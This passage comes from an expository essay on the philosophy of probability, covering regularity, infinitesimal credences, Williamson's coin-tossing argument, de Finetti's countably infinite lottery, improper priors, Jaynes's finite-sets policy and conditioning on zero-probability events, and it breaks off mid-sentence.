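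Costa discusses and rejects a different proposal, which replaces probability with a quantity called confidence. Confidence in "the Sun will always rise" is 1 as long as the Sun has risen every day, and drops to 0 at the first failure. A probability of 1 can never fall under Bayes' rule, but confidence can, because it does not obey that rule. However, confidence is 1 whether the Sun has risen twice or two million times. As Costa says, it is a rule for acting as though the law were true, and it does not measure how strongly to believe the law.

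In an infinite population, "100 per cent" is a weaker claim than "all". *Hr. Von Wright on the Logic of Induction* (Broad, 1944) distinguishes the two. If the first ten ravens in an endless sequence are white and all the rest are black, the proportion of black ravens tends to 100 per cent, although the law is false. There can even be infinitely many exceptions, if they are spread thinly enough. So when θ means the long-run proportion, a point mass on θ = 1 gives positive probability only to something weaker than the law. To be able to confirm "every raven is black", an observer has to give that statement itself a positive prior.

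## A fair coin that lands heads for ever: can infinitesimals replace zero?

Popper's assumption of independence rules out learning about ravens, but it is correct for a coin known to be fair. Suppose someone tosses the coin once a second, for ever. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a billion for n = 30. An endless run of heads contains all these shorter runs, so its probability cannot exceed 1/2ⁿ for any n. If probabilities are real numbers, it must therefore be 0. Yet the coin could land heads every time, because some infinite sequence must occur and this one is as possible as any other. Each of the others also has probability 0.

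Haldane's remedy for the ravens does not work here, because a point mass on "every toss lands heads" would contradict the assumption that the coin is fair. In 1980 the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead proposed allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Lewis explained the motive by saying, "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens." If the endless run of heads has an infinitesimal probability, then regularity, the requirement that every possible proposition have a probability above zero, can still hold.

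### Numbers smaller than every fraction

Lewis and Skyrms relied on the hyperreal numbers, which the logician Abraham Robinson had introduced in the 1960s. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) explains why such numbers exist. The construction starts with all the true statements about real numbers in a formal language that can name every real number but cannot express claims about arbitrary sets of them. It then adds a new symbol c and the statements that c is above 0, below 1, below 1/2, below 1/3 and so on. Any finite selection from this list can be true together, because c could stand for a positive real number smaller than the finitely many bounds in the selection. By the compactness theorem, the whole list can therefore be true together in some number system, and in that system c is an infinitesimal.

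The hyperreals obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Half of c is smaller than c, c² is infinitely smaller than c, and 1/c is larger than every ordinary whole number. The system also contains infinite whole numbers. The ratio of two infinitesimals can be an ordinary number; for example, 2c divided by c is 2.

In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg proved that every point between 0 and 1 can have the same infinitesimal probability, while the probability of each interval still equals its length to within an infinitesimal. An endless sequence of heads and tails corresponds to a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Howson infers in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* (2019) that every such sequence can have the same infinitesimal probability. Peter Loeb published a model in 1975 that is easier to picture. The number of tosses is an infinite whole number N, so there are 2^N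 possible sequences, each with probability 1/2^N.

### Williamson's argument

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that an endless run of heads must have probability zero even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Let R₁ be the event that every toss lands heads, and R₂ the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.

1. R₁ happens exactly when toss 1 lands heads and R₂ happens.
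2. The coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so P(R₁) = ½ P(R₂).
3. R₁ and R₂ are physically alike. Each is an endless run of heads at one-second intervals, and R₂ merely starts a second later. So P(R₁) = P(R₂).
4. It follows that P(R₁) = ½ P(R₁), and 0 is the only number equal to half of itself.

The algebra is the same for hyperreal numbers as for real ones, so an infinitesimal cannot escape it.

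Williamson supported step 3 by imagining a second, identical coin, first tossed at the same moment as the original coin's toss 2. An endless run of heads on the new coin should be as probable as R₁, since it is the same experiment with a different coin. It should also be as probable as R₂, because the tosses in those two runs happen at the same times. R₁ and R₂ should therefore be equally probable.

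### Are the two runs alike?

Ruth Weintraub answered in 2008 that R₂ can be more probable than R₁ because it requires heads on only some of the tosses in R₁. The new coin makes this reply harder to defend, because its tosses are not among the original coin's. As Easwaran notes, Weintraub accepts that an endless run of heads on the new coin is more probable than R₁. Two identical coins would then have different chances of landing heads for ever, depending on when the tossing began.

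Howson attacks step 3 by counting outcomes. R₁ contains one sequence, heads for ever, while R₂ contains two, because toss 1 can land either way before the run begins. If every sequence has probability ε, R₁ has probability ε and R₂ has 2ε, which agrees with step 2. Howson concludes that the events are not alike at all, and that Bernstein and Wattenberg had in effect refuted the argument decades before it was published.

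Their result shows that fairness and independence alone don't require the probability to be zero, so the argument depends on step 3. But Williamson's claim in step 3 was about physical processes, and counting sequences does not refute it. "The train is late" covers a late train in the rain and a late train in the dry, yet the rain may have nothing to do with the delay. Likewise, R₂ covers both results of toss 1, but toss 1 does not influence later tosses.

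Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) offer a more developed defence in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*. In their theory every set of outcomes has a probability, and only the empty set has probability zero. They construct the infinitesimals from the set of outcomes, so a probability makes sense only relative to a particular representation of the experiment. If the count starts at toss 1, R₁ has some probability ε and R₂ has 2ε. If the count starts at toss 2, R₂ has probability ε. According to Benci and colleagues, Williamson wrongly equates the probability of R₁ in the first representation with that of R₂ in the second.

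The philosopher Matthew Parker, a critic of regularity, replies that step 3 involves no such switch. It assumes that the laws of physics are the same at all times and that the chance of an event depends only on those laws and the local circumstances. If both assumptions are true, R₁ and R₂ have the same chance, and any model that makes R₂ twice as probable is inaccurate, wherever its count begins. Parker has the stronger argument. Benci and colleagues show that a regular model is consistent, but they acknowledge that regularity is in tension with invariance, the principle that moving an event in time or space leaves its probability unchanged.

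One could accept the asymmetry and deny that it matters. With real-valued probabilities, shifting an event along a sequence of fair tosses never changes its probability, though for the endless run this is true only because both probabilities are 0. In *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument* (2019), Howson restated the argument in terms of such shifts and concluded that it still fails. Elsewhere he points out that the shift changes the probability only by an infinitesimal, which in empirical terms seems "a more-than-acceptable margin of error". But zero also differs from ε by only an infinitesimal, so anyone who accepts that margin has no reason to object to giving the endless run probability zero.

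Easwaran suggests that our intuitions about the new coin may be weaker than Williamson supposed. Perhaps we judge only that its endless run is neither more nor less probable than R₁ or R₂, which is compatible with not ranking it against either. One could then give all three runs probability zero and rank R₁ below R₂ because R₁ entails R₂. Hyperreal probabilities don't allow runs to be unranked in this way, because any two hyperreal numbers are either equal or one is larger. Thong's counterexample is also directed at this ranking, so the proposal isn't a finished alternative.

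### A symmetrical spinner

Parker and several others have put forward another argument against regularity that needs only one experiment of finite length. A pointer spins on a disk and stops at a random point on the rim. Starting from any point p₀ on the rim, we can mark p₁ one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, p₂ another radian further, and so on without end. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no two marks coincide.

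Let S be the set of all the marks and S′ the set of all the marks except p₀. Rotating S by one radian moves p₀ to p₁, p₁ to p₂ and so on, which gives exactly S′. If the spinner is perfectly symmetrical, S and S′ should be equally probable. But S consists of S′ and the point p₀, so

$$P(S) = P(S') + P(p_0) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S) = P(S') \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(p_0) = 0$$

Benci and colleagues think this argument repeats Williamson's error, but it uses a single probability function throughout. A defender of regularity has to deny either that a perfectly symmetrical spinner is possible or that its probabilities must be exactly symmetrical, without even infinitesimal differences.

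Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, deny that symmetry under every rotation is an essential feature of the spinner. One of their models replaces the rim with m! equally spaced points, where m is an infinite whole number. Rotating it by any rational fraction of a turn moves these points onto one another and leaves every probability unchanged. Rotating it by one radian, an irrational fraction of a turn, moves the points off the set. They prove that no model of this type is symmetrical under all rotations. But a different choice of points gives exactly equal probabilities to intervals of equal length, provided each interval includes its starting point and excludes its end point.

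They also object that nobody has ever encountered an infinite sequence of tosses. People encounter very large numbers of tosses, which can be modelled by the endless list 1, 2, 3, … or by an infinite whole number N of tosses. In the second model, leaving out toss 1 makes the run shorter. All heads in the remaining N − 1 tosses has probability 1/2^(N−1), twice the probability of all heads in N tosses, as in any finite experiment. This is a good reason to use hyperreals to model very long experiments, but it doesn't answer Williamson's question about a sequence with one toss for each ordinary whole number.

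Bottazzi and Katz are more successful against the charge that only infinitesimal models are arbitrary. The usual real-valued model of the spinner makes the probability of an arc proportional to its length. Some sets of points are too irregular to have a length. If we accept the axiom of choice, a standard assumption about infinite sets, we can extend the model to some of these sets in many ways while keeping it symmetrical. If we consider only sets built from finitely many intervals, we do single out one real-valued model, but that model has a regular infinitesimal counterpart.

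The disagreement is therefore about which requirement to give up. Real-valued models of the spinner can preserve symmetry under every rotation, but they cannot be regular. Infinitesimal models can be regular if they give up symmetry under some rotations. Mancosu and Massas credit the new infinitesimal theories with reviving the debate, though they report that some philosophers remain dissatisfied. If probabilities are meant to describe how coins and spinners behave, symmetry is the more important requirement to keep, because physicists have a great deal of evidence that the laws of physics do not change from one second to the next, while no observed frequency could show that a chance is infinitesimal rather than zero.

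### Could anyone have an infinitesimal credence?

Regularity might still be a rule for credences, even if physical chances break it. A credence in R₁ would then need a particular infinitesimal value. Easwaran shows that an obvious way of calculating this value fails. If the tossing continued beyond all the ordinary whole numbers to some infinite number N, heads on every toss up to N would guarantee R₁, so R₁ should have a probability of at least 1/2^N. But for any infinitesimal, some infinite N makes 1/2^N larger. The probability of R₁ would then be greater than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no such hyperreal exists.

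Easwaran traces the failure to the set of ordinary whole numbers. The language of the hyperreal system can't describe this set, so the system's rules of calculation don't apply to events that involve the whole set. Benci and colleagues avoid the contradiction because their theory gives the run up to N a probability smaller than 1/2^N. The value for R₁ then depends on their choice of construction, which they accept is not unique.

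An agent's betting does little to determine her exact credence. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if R₁ happens. An agent whose credence is ε will accept the ticket as a gift but refuse to pay any positive price for it, because every positive real amount of money is more than ε dollars. The same is true if her credence is 2ε or ε². Easwaran argues that an agent with a credence of zero can behave the same way. The ticket has an expected value of zero for her, but she can still prefer a chance of winning with no risk of loss.

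Choices between tickets reveal more, since someone with credences of ε in R₁ and 2ε in R₂ would rather have the ticket on R₂. But Bottazzi and Katz describe an argument by Pruss that one can rescale the infinitesimal part of every probability without changing any decision that follows from expected utility. They reject it, objecting that the rescaled functions lie outside the part of the hyperreal system to which ordinary theorems carry over. That gives a mathematician a reason to prefer the original function, but it doesn't show that anything in the agent's conduct would make that function hers rather than a rescaled one.

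Easwaran extends the challenge from the agent's conduct to everything physical about her and her surroundings. He assumes that her credences depend on the physical facts, that real numbers can describe those facts completely, and that the rule connecting the facts to her credences is not extraordinarily complex, meaning that its existence does not depend on anything beyond standard set theory without the axiom of choice. But the existence of a function from real numbers to infinitesimals cannot be proved in that theory, because any infinitesimal can be used to define a set of real numbers that has no length, not even zero, and without the axiom of choice such sets might not exist. Easwaran concludes that nobody has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary proposition, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning hyperreals.

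A defender could reject the assumption about real numbers. If the voltage across a neuron could take hyperreal values, for example, a credence might too. Easwaran replies that a principle about rational belief is a poor reason to adopt a new physics, but doesn't object to using hyperreals for calculation. Bottazzi and Katz challenge the idea that infinitesimals add excess structure. In a system due to Edward Nelson, infinitesimals are already among the real numbers, and adding the word "standard" to the language of mathematics lets us pick them out. A related theory provides a regular model of the spinner without the full axiom of choice. These results make infinitesimals look less exotic, but they don't explain what would give an agent a credence of ε rather than 2ε.

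### Finite evidence and an infinitesimal prior

Infinitesimals do help an observer learn from an event whose real-valued probability is 0. Suppose the observer learns that R₂ has happened and asks whether toss 1 also landed heads. With real-valued probabilities, the usual ratio for P(R₁ given R₂) is 0 divided by 0. With infinitesimals, it is ε divided by 2ε, which is 1/2, the correct value for a fair coin. Benci and colleagues count this as a major advantage of regular probabilities, though theories that treat conditional probability as basic can also supply such values.

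Infinitesimals do not help with ordinary evidence. Suppose that an observer gives an infinitesimal prior ε to the hypothesis that a coin has two heads, and the rest of her credence to the hypothesis that it is fair. As with the stranger's coin, each head doubles the odds, so n heads in a row multiply them by 2ⁿ:

$$\text{posterior odds} = 2^n \times \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \approx 2^n\varepsilon$$

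This is infinitesimal for every ordinary whole number n. If 2ⁿε were at least as large as some positive real number r, then ε would be at least r/2ⁿ. But r/2ⁿ is also a positive real number, and ε is smaller than every positive real number. The table compares her with observers who start from other priors.

| Heads in a row | Odds from a prior of one in a million | Odds from a prior of ε | Odds from a prior of 0 |
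|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 : 1,000,000 | about ε | 0 |
| 20 | about 1.05 : 1 | about 1,048,576 ε | 0 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁸⁴ : 1 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ε | 0 |

Twenty heads in a row are enough to raise a prior of one in a million to even odds. Raising an infinitesimal prior ε to even odds would take about log₂(1/ε) heads, which is larger than every ordinary whole number.

The same is true of any hypothesis H and evidence E. Since "H and E" is never more probable than H,

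$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If P(H) is infinitesimal and P(E) is not, the right-hand side is infinitesimal too, because P(E) is at least as large as some positive real number. Lewis complains that an agent with a zero prior is stubborn. Easwaran uses this result to reply that an agent with an infinitesimal prior is just as stubborn about evidence that has an ordinary positive probability. If the rest of her credence is spread evenly, as in the earlier examples, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would raise a prior of ε for "this coin is exactly fair" to only about 25ε, and 100 black ravens would raise the same prior for "all ravens are black" to only about 101ε.

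The exception is evidence that is itself infinitesimally probable. For the observer who suspects a two-headed coin, this means evidence to which the fair-coin hypothesis gives an infinitesimal probability, δ. An endless run of heads would be such evidence, if anyone could observe it. The two-headed hypothesis gives it probability 1, so her posterior odds in favour of two heads would be about ε/δ. These odds are about even if δ equals ε, infinitely large (about 1/ε) if δ is ε², and still infinitesimal (about √ε) if δ is √ε. Even an endless run of heads would therefore convince her only if δ were small enough compared with ε, and if Easwaran is right, nothing about her could determine how they compare.

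## A lottery over all the whole numbers: equal weights and limits of finite problems

A lottery has one ticket for each of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and exactly one ticket wins. In a fair draw, every ticket should have the same probability p of winning. We have seen that p cannot be a positive real number, because enough tickets would then add up to more than 1. Under countable additivity p cannot be 0 either, because the probabilities of all the tickets would then add up to 0 instead of 1. The same argument applies to an endless list of rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, so no countably additive prior can give them all the same probability.

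An even spread over coin biases avoids this difficulty because there are uncountably many biases. An infinitesimal p would make the lottery possible, but ordinary evidence could never raise it to a positive real number, as we saw with the coin that lands heads forever. De Finetti also kept the weights equal, by giving up countable additivity, and many statisticians do so by letting the weights add up to infinity.

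### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti set each ticket's probability p to 0 and required additivity only for finitely many events at a time. Any finite set of tickets then has probability 0, and the set of all tickets has probability 1. He found countable additivity stranger, because it requires some finite set of tickets to have at least 99 per cent of the probability. He objected that a purely formal axiom should not force such a bias on anyone.

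An agent who gives each ticket in de Finetti's lottery a credence of 0 should be willing to promise, for nothing, to pay a dollar if that ticket wins. If she makes this promise for every ticket, she is certain to lose a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and de Finetti used Dutch books to test whether credences are coherent. He replied that the test covers only finitely many bets. The test assumes that a package of fair bets is itself fair, which is nearly true of two or three small bets but may be false of infinitely many. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, contends that a standard objection to infinite Dutch books is too quick because it fails to distinguish different ways random quantities can converge.

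The mathematician Lester Dubins found a worse problem, which Howson discusses in *Beyond Finite Additivity*. A screen displays a whole number. According to hypothesis A, de Finetti's lottery picked it. According to hypothesis B, it came from a process that picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. An agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. If the number is 7, which has probability 0 under A and 1/128 under B, her credence in A drops to 0. The same would happen with any other number, so she knows before she looks at the screen that she will reject A, yet her credence in A is still 1/2.

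De Finetti granted that this looks paradoxical but thought people would get used to it. Howson considers it a real inconsistency and proposes a rule to exclude it: if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. In de Finetti's lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on all have probability 1, but they cannot all be true because some ticket wins, so the rule excludes the lottery. The rule is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson defends it by arguing that certainty should carry over from premises to whatever follows from them.

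Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, discuss the worry that the reasons for countable additivity also apply to uncountably many propositions. If Howson's rule covered uncountable sets, it would also ban the even spread over coin biases. Howson answers that nobody measures an exact irrational number, only an interval around it, and that a line can't be cut into more than countably many intervals. This answer works well for measurements but less well for hypotheses, since theorists do propose exact laws. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, considers the debate over countable additivity unsettled.

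### Two tickets

Let X and Y be the winning numbers in two independent lotteries of de Finetti's kind. Suppose X is 1,000. Only 1,000 values of Y are no larger than this, and a finite set of values has probability 0, so Y is larger than X with probability 1. The same is true for every other value of X. By the same reasoning, given any value of Y, X is larger with probability 1. But before anyone sees either number, the two lotteries are alike, so the probability that Y is larger cannot exceed 1/2.

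This could not happen with finitely many possibilities. If exactly one of C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ is true, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid C_1)P(C_1) + \cdots + P(A \mid C_n)P(C_n)$$

This is a weighted average, so P(A) must lie between the smallest and the largest of the conditional probabilities. De Finetti called this property conglomerability. Countably additive probabilities have it for every countable list of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities. The two lotteries lack it, because the probability that Y is larger is 1 given each value of X but at most 1/2 overall. By a 1984 theorem of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, this failure, called non-conglomerability, occurs under quite general conditions for any probability that is additive only for finitely many events, given some countable list of such possibilities.

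It can also cost money. Suppose the larger number wins 100 dollars, split if the numbers are equal. Before the draw, an agent values ticket X at 50 dollars, so she buys it for 49. Whatever number she then sees on it, she becomes sure that Y is larger, so she sells the ticket for one cent. She has lost 48.99 dollars, and she could have predicted the loss. This example is harder to dismiss than the promises about every ticket because only two trades took place. De Finetti could still object that her plan involves infinitely many conditional trades, one for each number she might have seen.

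### Weights that add up to infinity

The other method is to give every hypothesis a weight of 1 and accept that the total is infinite. Statisticians call this an improper prior. It is not a probability distribution, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between prior weights. If the products of weight and likelihood have a finite sum, dividing each product by that sum gives an ordinary posterior.

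Suppose that an ordinary lottery has N tickets, numbered 1 to N, and that an observer who doesn't know N gives weight 1 to every whole number it could be. She draws a ticket at random and gets number 10. The likelihood is 0 if N is below 10 and 1/N otherwise, so the products are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, and she has no posterior. She puts the ticket back, draws again and gets number 4. The likelihood of both draws is 1/N² for every N from 10 upwards, and these products add up to about 0.105. Her posterior is therefore

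$$P(N \mid \text{tickets 10 and 4}) \approx \frac{1/N^2}{0.105} \qquad (N \ge 10)$$

She now gives a probability of about 0.095 to exactly 10 tickets, 0.54 to at most 20, and 0.095 to more than 100.

We can see how the two cases differ by replacing the improper prior with a proper one that gives equal probability to each value of N from 1 to some maximum M. The table shows the probability that the lottery has at most 1,000 tickets.

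| Maximum M | After drawing ticket 10 | After drawing tickets 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| One trillion | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Limit as M grows | 0 | 0.99 |

After one draw, the answer depends on an arbitrary maximum. After two, the maximum hardly matters.

The probability of "there are exactly 10 tickets" can reach 0.095 even though its prior, 1/M, tends to 0. This is because the probability of drawing tickets 10 and 4 also shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the ratio of the two stays nearly constant. If M is enormous, drawing two such low tickets is very improbable beforehand. Ordinary evidence would not be enough, just as it is not enough for an infinitesimal prior. Learning that N is even, for example, would double the probability of 10 tickets to about 2/M, which still tends to 0.

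### Jaynes's finite-sets policy

Jaynes thought that most paradoxes about infinite sets come from taking the limit too early. He opens *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, with a remark by the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss that infinity is only a figure of speech, "the true meaning being a limit". His remedy, the finite-sets policy, comes to this:

1. Replace the infinite set with a finite one, and specify how it will grow.
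2. Do all the arithmetic on the finite set, including any conditioning on evidence.
3. Let the set grow only at the end, and see whether the result approaches a limit.
4. If there is no limit, or if the limit depends on how the set grew, treat the original question as incomplete.

The policy allows an improper prior only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, as in the table. Under it, de Finetti's lottery is not a legitimate object. Jaynes thought the real issue behind finite additivity was whether "an infinite number of zeroes can add up to one", and he answered no.

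For the two tickets, suppose that each lottery has N numbers. If X is i, there are N − i larger values of Y, so

$$P(Y > X \mid X = i) = \frac{N-i}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y > X) = \frac{N-1}{2N} \to \frac12$$

X and Y are drawn independently from a fair lottery over the numbers 1 to N. When N is a million, the probability that Y is larger than X is 0.999 if X is 1,000, but only 0.1 if X is 900,000. As N grows, this probability tends to 1 if X stays at 1,000, and to 0 if X stays a fixed distance below N. De Finetti's lottery over all the whole numbers has only values of the first kind, which stay fixed as N grows, although half the values in the finite lottery are above N/2. For every N, the overall probability that Y is larger is an average of the conditional probabilities, so non-conglomerability never appears in the finite lotteries.

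The limit of 1/2 holds only if both lotteries grow at the same rate. *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* also works out the case in which X has M possible values and Y has N. If M is always half of N, the probability that Y is larger tends to 3/4, and if M is always twice N, it tends to 1/4. The answer depends on the ratio of M to N, which isn't specified by calling both lotteries infinite.

Jaynes treats a more elaborate puzzle in the same way. A four-sided die has faces for an electron, a positron, a muon and an antimuon. Someone tosses it many times and records the results in a row, but whenever a particle lands next to its antiparticle, both vanish from the record. A player sees the final record and must give the probability that the last toss caused an annihilation. Given the record just before the last toss, the probability is at most 1/4, because at most one face can annihilate the last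 particle in the row. Given the final record, it seems to be at least 3/4. A record that ends in an electron could have come from one shorter record, by adding the electron, or from three longer ones, by an annihilation. If these four earlier records have equal weight, the probability of an annihilation is 3/4.

Jaynes replies that a fair die does not give equal weight to all records, because some arise from far more sequences of tosses than others. Suppose that there were n tosses and that y particles remain. Then (n − y)/2 of the tosses caused annihilations. The first toss could not have done so, and nothing in the record favours any of the others, so for large n the probability that the last one did is very nearly

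$$\frac{n-y}{2(n-1)}$$

After 101 tosses, this is 1/4 if 51 particles remain and 1/10 if 81 remain. The original puzzle did not mention n, which the player needs in order to answer.

These solutions are convincing for lotteries and dice, since nobody can build a machine with infinitely many tickets, and a finite machine has a definite N. They are harder to apply to hypotheses, because the possible laws of gravitation already seem to form an infinite set, and it isn't obvious which sequence of finite sets should have that set as its limit.

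### Does the policy answer the Popperians?

In April 2011 the policy came up in an argument about Popper on LessWrong, a discussion site where Bayesian views are common. In *reply to benelliott about popper issues*, curi, a defender of Popper, had complained that any evidence supports infinitely many theories. Seeing ten white swans fits the theory that all swans are white, but it fits equally well with countless theories on which all swans are black and the observer was hallucinating. If some other criterion is used to choose between these theories, curi added, then that criterion alone determines the choice and the idea of support is useless.

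Another user replied that Jaynes had solved the problem of infinitely many hypotheses by working only with convergent limits. According to the user, this keeps the total plausibility of any set finite and lets a reasoner give one hypothesis a high probability while infinitely many others have a low total probability.

A prior can be arranged like that, but the finite-sets policy doesn't produce one. As with the rival laws about ravens, if two theories predict the swans equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If the prior is uniform over N theories, each starts with 1/N, which tends to 0 as N grows. A reasoner who wants "all swans are white" to end up more probable than its equally predictive rivals has to give it a higher prior. So curi was right about such theories, but that doesn't make support useless, because seeing white swans still raises the probability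 of all of them relative to theories that predicted some other colour.

The coin of unknown bias gives a numerical example of how little the policy does for exact hypotheses. A grid of N + 1 equally spaced values, 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, replaces the continuum of biases, and each value has a prior of 1/(N + 1). N must be even so that the grid includes 0.5. The table gives the probability that the coin is exactly fair before and after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads.

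| N | Before the tosses | After the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | more than 0.99999 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000025 |

With ten steps, the nearest rivals are 0.4 and 0.6, and the tosses nearly rule them out. On finer grids, many biases close to 0.5 predict the result almost as well, so the probability of exactly 0.5 tends to zero, the value that the uniform density gave directly. The earlier point mass of one half on exactly 0.5 still leads to a probability of about 0.96 on any fine grid, but the order of limits plays no part in that result.

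The number of tosses can also grow without limit. If the grid stays fixed and the tosses keep splitting evenly, the probability of a fair coin tends to 1. Reaching 0.95 takes about 1.8 N² tosses, or 1.8 million when N is 1,000. If the grid gets finer fast enough as the tosses accumulate, the probability tends to 0. The policy requires someone to specify which happens. For a coin whose bias could be any real number, no amount of tossing justifies stopping at a particular grid.

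### The order of the numbers

In the fair lottery, the limiting probability can depend on the choice of finite sets. Half of the first N whole numbers are even, give or take one number, so the probability of an even ticket tends to 1/2. But if the whole numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, and the share of even numbers among the first N listed tends to 1/3. Other orders give any share between 0 and 1. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, uses the same example and accepts the result. He concludes that the question "What is the probability that an integer is even?" has no answer until someone specifies the limiting process.

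Sometimes there is no limit even in the usual order. Among the numbers up to 999,999, exactly one in nine begins with the digit 1. Among those up to 1,999,999, the share is about 0.56. The share keeps swinging between about these values as the range grows, so the policy gives no answer. De Finetti's lottery, extended to all sets of whole numbers, must give the set of numbers beginning with 1 some probability. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that such an extension exists, but the proof does not show how to calculate its values.

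In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild turns this difficulty into a theorem by proving that a computable probability measure must be countably additive if its events can all be built from a countable collection of basic ones. De Finetti's lottery shows why. A computer receives a set of whole numbers as an endless stream of facts, such as "it contains 1" and "it contains 2", and must print better and better approximations to the set's probability, the first after reading only finitely many facts.

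If the set contains all the whole numbers, the correct answer is 1, so the computer must at some point print a value close to 1. By then it has read only that the set contains each number from 1 to some number m. The next fact could be that the set contains nothing above m, in which case the set is finite, its probability is 0, and the printed value is wrong. More memory or speed would not prevent this error. Lopez-Wild infers that people, whose computing power is limited, cannot have coherent credences that are additive only for finitely many events. Since nobody is obliged to do the impossible, he concludes that countable additivity is the right standard for them.

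The theorem depends on how the computer receives the set. If it gets a finite description instead, such as "the multiples of 3" or "every number except 7", it can easily calculate the set's limiting share of the whole numbers in their usual order, which is 1/3 for the first and 1 for the second. The shares of finitely many non-overlapping sets add up, and each single number has a share of 0, as de Finetti wanted. A person could therefore have such credences about sets that repeat in a regular pattern. Lopez-Wild's argument is strongest against someone who claims to have them about every set of whole numbers.

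### Ignorance and unequal priors

De Finetti's lottery treats single tickets equally, but it cannot do the same for all similar sets of tickets. The philosopher John Norton proposes a strict standard of fairness called label independence, under which true statements about chances must stay true however we rearrange the numbers on the tickets. Let e be the probability of the even tickets. A rearrangement can swap the even and odd labels, so the odd tickets also have probability e, and e must be 1/2. But another rearrangement can put the even labels on the tickets that used to be multiples of 4, because both sets are infinite and leave infinitely many tickets out. The multiples of 4 must then have probability e too, and so must the numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 3 when divided by 4. Every ticket is in exactly one of these four sets, so e must be 1/4. No additive probability, countably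 additive or not, can make e both 1/2 and 1/4.

The even spread over the numbers from 0 to 1 is also even only relative to a chosen scale. Norton (2019), in *Uncountable Problems*, relabels each point with a smooth function, y = √(1 − x²). The intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 are equally probable, but the function sends the first to the interval from about 0.866 to 1 and the second to the interval from 0 to about 0.866, which have probabilities of about 0.134 and 0.866 under the even spread. The only smooth relabellings that preserve the even spread are leaving every number unchanged and replacing x with 1 − x.

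In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton argues that additive probabilities run from belief to disbelief and have no room for complete ignorance, because a low probability for a proposition means a high probability for its negation. Someone who knew nothing about a lottery would have no reason to think her evidence supports "ticket 1 or ticket 2" more strongly than "ticket 1", but additivity ranks it higher unless ticket 2 has probability zero. For perfectly uniform chances, Norton adopts rules that are not probabilities. In his version for a continuum of outcomes, a finite set is "very unlikely", and any set as large as the continuum is "as likely as not" if the outcomes it leaves out are just as numerous.

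Such rules respect the symmetry, but they do not supply the ratios that Bayes' rule needs. An observer who wants to multiply prior odds by Bayes factors has to give up complete neutrality. Over a countably infinite list of hypotheses, a proper and countably additive prior always gives some hypotheses more probability than others. It also has a most probable hypothesis, or several tied, because only finitely many can have a probability above any given positive number.

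She can still choose how unequal the weights are. If the nth hypothesis has a prior of 1/2ⁿ, the first seven hold more than 99 per cent of the probability. If it has a prior of 1/(n(n + 1)), which also adds up to 1, the first 99 hold 99 per cent. The two priors differ much more further down the list. If each independent observation favours the millionth hypothesis by a factor of 2, raising it to even odds takes a million observations under the first prior and 40 under the second. Under either prior, swapping the first and millionth hypotheses would swap their probabilities, and the axioms allow either order.

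## A point on a great circle: learning something that had probability zero

Evidence can have probability zero too. Suppose an observer spreads her credence over a continuous quantity, such as the length of a rod, and then measures it exactly. Whatever length she finds had probability zero beforehand, so the usual ratio for the probability of A given B, P(A and B)/P(B), is 0/0.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, imagines a random point on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. The equator has no area, so its probability is zero and the formula for conditional probability is undefined. Yet if the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. We can try to get this answer by replacing the equator with a thin strip, which has an area, and letting the strip shrink. If the strip is the same width all the way around,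 half of it lies in the west, however thin it is. But Hájek points out that the strips could also be wider in the west than in the east. If the western half is always twice as wide, the answer tends to 2/3.

### One circle, two answers

Two natural shapes also give different probabilities, so the discrepancy doesn't depend on using lopsided strips. Suppose the point lies on a particular half-circle from the North Pole to the South Pole. How probable is it that the point is within 30° of the equator? That stretch covers the central 60° of the half-circle's 180°.

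One natural shape is a band of constant width, containing every point within a small distance ε of the half-circle's great circle. Rotating the sphere can slide the band along itself, so equal arcs have equal areas beside them. On a sphere of radius 1, the area beside an arc of α radians is 2α sin ε. The central 60° is π/3 radians and the half-circle is π, so

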